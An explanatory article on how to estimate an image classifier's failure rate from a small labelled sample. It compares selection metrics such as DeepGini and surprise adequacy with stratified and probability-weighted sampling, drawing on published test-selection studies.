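A company may have a million photographs from its own cameras but only enough money to label 200 of them. Running the network on all the photographs, with or without perturbations, takes little compute, but the company cannot tell whether a prediction is right until a person has labelled the image. It could choose the 200 images at random, but many researchers instead use a selection metric, a score that needs no labels, to pick images that the network probably gets wrong. This finds more failures for the same number of labels, so the failure rate among the chosen images is higher than the rate in the whole pool.

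Most research on this problem measures ordinary accuracy, sometimes on perturbed images. The same arithmetic applies to robust accuracy, because each seed either passes or fails.

### What selection metrics measure

Uncertainty metrics use the probabilities that a network assigns to the possible labels. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, give the formula for the DeepGini score of an input with label probabilities p₁ to pₘ:

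Gini score = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

DeepGini gives an image with probabilities of 0.51, 0.47 and 0.02 a score of 0.52, and one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 a score of 0.04. The exact formula seems to matter little. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) reports that entropy, an older measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, works as well as DeepGini. Uncertainty predicts errors imperfectly. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* found correlations of about 0.4 between its uncertainty metrics and wrong predictions on real images.

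Surprise metrics compare the activity of a network's internal units on a new input with their activity on the training data. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances between patterns of activity:

DSA = distance to the nearest training input of the predicted class / distance to the nearest training input of any other class

If these distances are 2 and 8, the score is 0.25. If they are 6 and 5, the score is 1.2, and the input resembles another class more than the predicted one. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how rare the pattern is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the pattern's estimated density among the training data, so unusual inputs score high. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* gives the formula without the negative logarithm, which would make unusual inputs score low, so readers should check whether high scores mean unusual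 inputs before comparing papers.

Diversity metrics, such as neuron coverage and geometric diversity, score a whole set of inputs. Geometric diversity represents each image as a list of features and measures the squared volume that these lists span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while two similar images with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score only 0.01. Aghababaeyan and colleagues combine geometric diversity with the Gini score because many wrong predictions can have the same cause, and an engineer learns little more from labelling fifty nearly identical failures than from labelling one.

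### Why flagged inputs overstate the failure rate

Suppose a selection metric flags 1,000 of the 10,000 images in a pool. The network fails on 40% of the flagged images and on 2% of the rest. That makes 400 + 180 = 580 failures, a true failure rate of 5.8%.

A researcher who labels 200 flagged images will find about 80 failures, but reporting a failure rate of 40% would overstate the true rate almost sevenfold. Even after labelling all 1,000 flagged images, the researcher would know only that the pool contains between 400 and 9,400 failures.

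If the researcher labels 100 images from each group, about 42 of the 200 will be failures. The raw failure rate is then 21%, which is still far too high because flagged images make up half the sample but only a tenth of the pool. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the pool corrects this:

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

This is a stratified estimate, and the groups are called strata. For groups with pool shares W, failure rates p and sample sizes n,

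standard error = √(Σ W² · p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 1.4 percentage points here, compared with 1.7 for 200 images drawn at random from the whole pool. The stratified sample therefore gives a slightly more precise estimate and more than three times as many failures. The table compares several ways to use 200 labels.

| Flagged and other images labelled | Failures expected | Raw failure rate | Weighted estimate | Standard error |
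|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 0 | 80 | 40% | Not possible | – |
| 150 and 50 | 61 | 30.5% | 5.8% | 1.8 points |
| 100 and 100 | 42 | 21% | 5.8% | 1.4 points |
| 56 and 144 | 25 | 12.6% | 5.8% | 1.2 points |
| 20 and 180 | 12 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 1.4 points |
| Random draw from the pool | 12 | 5.8% | Not needed | 1.7 points |

The split of 56 and 144 gives the smallest standard error. It follows Neyman allocation, which makes each group's sample size proportional to the size of the group multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. The researcher has to estimate those standard deviations beforehand, for example from a small pilot sample. An engineer who also wants failures to study might reasonably accept a slightly larger standard error and choose 100 and 100.

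The standard error can be misleading when failures are rare, as with any percentage near zero. A sample of 100 images from the unflagged group has a 13% chance of containing no failures, and the formula would then give a standard error of only 0.5 points.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The stratified estimate is a special case of a general formula. Let N be the size of the pool, let zᵢ be 1 if the network fails on input i and 0 if it does not, and let cᵢ be the chance that input i enters the sample. Then, summing over the sampled inputs,

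estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ zᵢ / cᵢ

Dividing by the chance of selection weights each sampled input by the number of inputs it represents in the pool. In the 100-and-100 sample, a flagged image has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each flagged failure counts as 10. Every other image has a 1 in 90 chance, so each failure among those counts as 90. With 40 flagged failures and 2 others, the estimate is (400 + 180)/10,000, again 5.8%.

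The formula is unbiased if every input has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Its average over many repeated samples then equals the true rate. Many uses of selection metrics break this condition by labelling only the highest-scoring inputs. The other inputs have no chance of selection, so no weighting can correct the result. Reserving some of the labels for a random draw from the rest of the pool fixes this.

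*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compares eight sampling methods. One draws inputs with replacement, with probability proportional to a selection metric. If πᵢ is the probability of picking input i on any one of n draws, n·πᵢ replaces cᵢ in the formula, which gives the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator.

Each method had 200 labels and ran 30 times on nine image classifiers. The table shows how many wrong predictions four of the methods found on average over three networks per dataset. All but simple random sampling used the network's confidence (its highest label probability) to guide selection.

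| Sampling method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Stratified by confidence | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Chance proportional to one minus confidence | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

DeepEST, which Guerriero and colleagues introduced in 2021, samples more from areas where it has already found suspicious inputs and corrects its estimate for this. It usually found the most failures but gave some of the least accurate estimates. On MNIST, sampling inputs in proportion to one minus the network's confidence found almost five times as many failures as random sampling, with similarly accurate estimates. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the networks were wrong on about 40% of images and simple random and stratified sampling gave some of the best estimates. Sampling by confidence is therefore most useful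 for an accurate network, because a random sample would contain few failures.

### When one failure dominates the estimate

Unequal chances of selection become risky when a network makes a confident mistake. Suppose the average confidence in a pool is 95%, and the chance of selection is proportional to one minus confidence. An image with a confidence of 99.9% then has one-fiftieth of the average chance of selection. If it enters a sample of 200 draws and the network is wrong, that one failure adds 25 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Most samples contain no such image, so their estimates tend to be a little low. The estimator is still unbiased, but a researcher who can label only one sample may get an estimate far from the true rate.

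Guerriero and colleagues observed such jumps in one of their methods, which chooses a group of inputs with similar scores and then draws an input from it at random. In three cases, its error was smaller with 50 labels than with 800. A simple safeguard is to make half of the draws uniformly from the whole pool. Each input then has at least half the average chance of selection, so a single failure in 200 draws can add at most one percentage point to the estimate. The estimator has to use each input's combined chance of selection.

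### Fifteen metrics and three purposes

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 selection metrics for finding failures, estimating accuracy and choosing data for retraining. They used images, film reviews and Android apps. Some test sets contained only original data. In most of the others, half the inputs were shifted in one of five ways: by corruption, adversarial attack, the passage of time, a change of data source or a change in label frequencies. With budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, there were 1,640 scenarios in total.

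The table gives average results for the 22 classification settings, with an average budget of 125 labels.

| Selection metric | Wrong predictions found | Error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105 | 73.1 points |
| DeepGini | 59 | 35.9 points |
| Entropy | 59 | 35.5 points |
| Geometric diversity | 16 | 2.2 points |
| Random selection | 16 | 2.0 points |

DSA was the best metric for finding failures but the worst for estimating accuracy. On Android apps from 2019, a network with 96% accuracy mislabelled every app that DSA selected, so treating those apps as representative would give an estimated accuracy of 0%. DSA was also the worst metric for choosing retraining data. Retraining on the inputs it selected lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average, while retraining on inputs chosen for section coverage raised it by 4.37 points.

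In the settings closest to a robustness study, half the inputs were adversarial examples. In the three classification settings of this kind, accuracy estimates from random selection were off by 1.3 to 4.0 points, while those from DeepGini were off by 20.5 to 45.1 points. The ranking of the metrics changed little between kinds of shift.

Zhang and colleagues advise testers to choose diverse inputs when estimating accuracy, and they count random selection among the metrics that encourage diversity. Their results more directly support random selection, which had the lowest average error in classification and took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 144 seconds for geometric diversity. A random sample also has a known margin of error, which a set chosen for geometric diversity lacks because it may contain too many unusual images.

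The average error of 22.7 points that Zhang and colleagues report for DeepEST needs more caution. They calculated accuracy directly from the selected inputs and do not mention DeepEST's correction for uneven sampling, which their figures suggest they left out. For an MNIST network with a true error rate of 1.3%, the network misclassified an average of about 35 of the 125 images DeepEST selected, a raw error rate of 27.8%. That is 26.5 points above the true rate, almost exactly the error of 26.35 points that they report. The experiment therefore shows how misleading DeepEST's raw failure rate is, but not how well the complete method estimates accuracy.

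Methods designed to select a representative sample need no correction, so the lack of one cannot explain their errors. Cross-entropy sampling picks inputs so that the activity of the network's units has a similar distribution in the sample and in the pool. On networks that predict a car's steering angle, its average error was 10.0%, compared with 1.6% for random selection.

### When selection methods fail

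The Android result depended on a metric that separated right predictions from wrong ones very well. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks*, examined when 11 selection methods stop working. Methods for finding failures had trouble with inputs that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence, and with inputs that it classifies wrongly but with high confidence. They select the first kind, which wastes labelling effort, and miss the second. On such data, the methods' score for finding failures fell by up to 86.85%. This is the worst case from a study designed to look for weaknesses, so it does not show how often a team would see such a drop in practice.

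Confident errors are a particular concern in robustness studies because a strong attack can push an image well past the boundary between two labels. The network may then assign high confidence to the wrong label, and a metric calculated on the attacked image could rank it among the safest in the pool.

Hu and colleagues also found that how well methods for estimating accuracy work depends on which of the network's layers they use. With an unsuitable layer, these methods can do worse than random selection. A team with few labels has little evidence for choosing a layer, whereas simple random sampling does not require this choice.

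### Metrics that change direction between networks

Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether selection metrics can be used to find failures consistently. They divided 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at random into 40 groups of 25. For each group, they calculated the metric and the network's accuracy, then measured the Spearman rank correlation between the two across groups. A metric that assigns high scores to likely failures should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. They did this for clean images, images attacked with AutoAttack, and images with ordinary corruptions such as changes in brightness. The table gives the correlations for five networks trained to resist attacks.

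| Network | LSA, clean | LSA, attacked | DSA, clean | DSA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.82 | −0.94 |
| Carmon | −0.09 | 0.18 | −0.88 | −0.95 |
| Rebuffi | 0.91 | −0.96 | −0.85 | −0.94 |
| Gowal70 | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.89 | −0.95 |
| Gowal28 | −0.11 | 0.28 | −0.93 | −0.96 |

High LSA scores on attacked images went with low accuracy for Rebuffi and Gowal70 but with high accuracy for Engstrom. For Rebuffi, the correlation also changed sign between clean images (0.91) and attacked ones (−0.96). Using 300 internal features instead of 100 reversed the clean-image correlation for Rebuffi too, from 0.91 to −0.84. A team that chose LSA because it worked on one network could therefore end up labelling the safest inputs of another.

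DSA was much more consistent on clean and attacked images, which fits its success at finding failures in the study by Zhang and colleagues. On corrupted images, its correlations ranged only from −0.04 to −0.40. With 40 groups, two unrelated quantities often correlate at up to about 0.3 in either direction, so most of these values are weak evidence of a relationship.

Some of these results are hard to explain. If a group's score is the average of its images' scores, random grouping should not make a correlation much stronger than it is for individual images. Correlations above 0.9 are therefore surprising, given that *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* found 0.4 for uncertainty metrics. DeepGini's correlation with accuracy was also positive for all six networks on clean images, which would mean that networks do better on images they are less certain about. A reversed scale in the code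 could produce this, and Ghamizi and colleagues do not discuss it. The exact correlations need replication, but the change of direction for LSA is too large to be due to chance.

If a metric flags inputs that are less likely to fail, a weighted estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased. Suppose that the 1,000 flagged images in the earlier example fail at only 1% and the other 9,000 at 6.3%, so that the pool's failure rate is still 5.8%. With 100 labels from each group, the raw failure rate would be about 3.7%, which is too low, and a bad metric can make this error any size. The weighted estimate would still average 5.8%, but its standard error would be 2.2 points, compared with 1.7 for a random sample.

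### Weighting for use in the field

A pool may contain the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions. Engineers who test the reliability of ordinary software have long dealt with this by means of an operational profile, a description of how likely each kind of use is. If qᵢ is the share of expected use that input i represents, the estimate becomes

estimated failure rate in use = Σ qᵢ · zᵢ / cᵢ

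When all inputs are equally likely in use, every qᵢ is 1/N and the formula is the same as before.

For example, suppose half the photographs in a pool show daylight and half show night, and a network fails on 4% of the daylight images and 20% of the night ones. Its failure rate on the pool is 12%. If only 10% of the photographs in use will be taken at night, the expected failure rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20%, or 5.6%. If the night share is actually 20%, the expected rate rises to 7.2%. The margin of error from sampling does not include mistakes in the profile, so a study should report how the estimate changes under other plausible profiles.

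The experiments in *DeepSample* do not test this step. For image classification, Guerriero and colleagues used the held-out parts of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as their operational data and weighted every image equally. This is a fair test of the sampling methods, but it does not show how well a company could estimate the profile of its own users.

### Failures that need no label

Robustness studies can identify some failures without labels, by the same reasoning as DLFuzz. If a perturbation changes the predicted label but not the correct one, the image counts as a failure in robust accuracy. Researchers need labels only for images whose predictions do not change, to check whether those predictions are right.

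Suppose the company attacks a random 10,000 of its million photographs and the predicted label changes on 4,000 of them. It can count those as failures without labelling them. It then labels a random 200 of the other 6,000 and finds that 190 of the predictions, or 95%, are right. The estimated share of images that kept a correct prediction under attack is 0.6 × 95%, or 57%. The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points for the 10,000 images and about 2.0 for the full million. Labelling 200 images chosen at random from all 10,000 would have given a margin of 6.9 points.

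This is stratified sampling with one group whose failure rate is already known to be 100%. Running the attack on thousands of unlabelled images requires more computing, and the 57% is still an estimate of an upper bound. The company should also have people inspect a random sample of the 4,000 changed images. If 5% of them no longer show the original object clearly, up to 200 of the failures may not be real, which could raise the estimate by up to two points.
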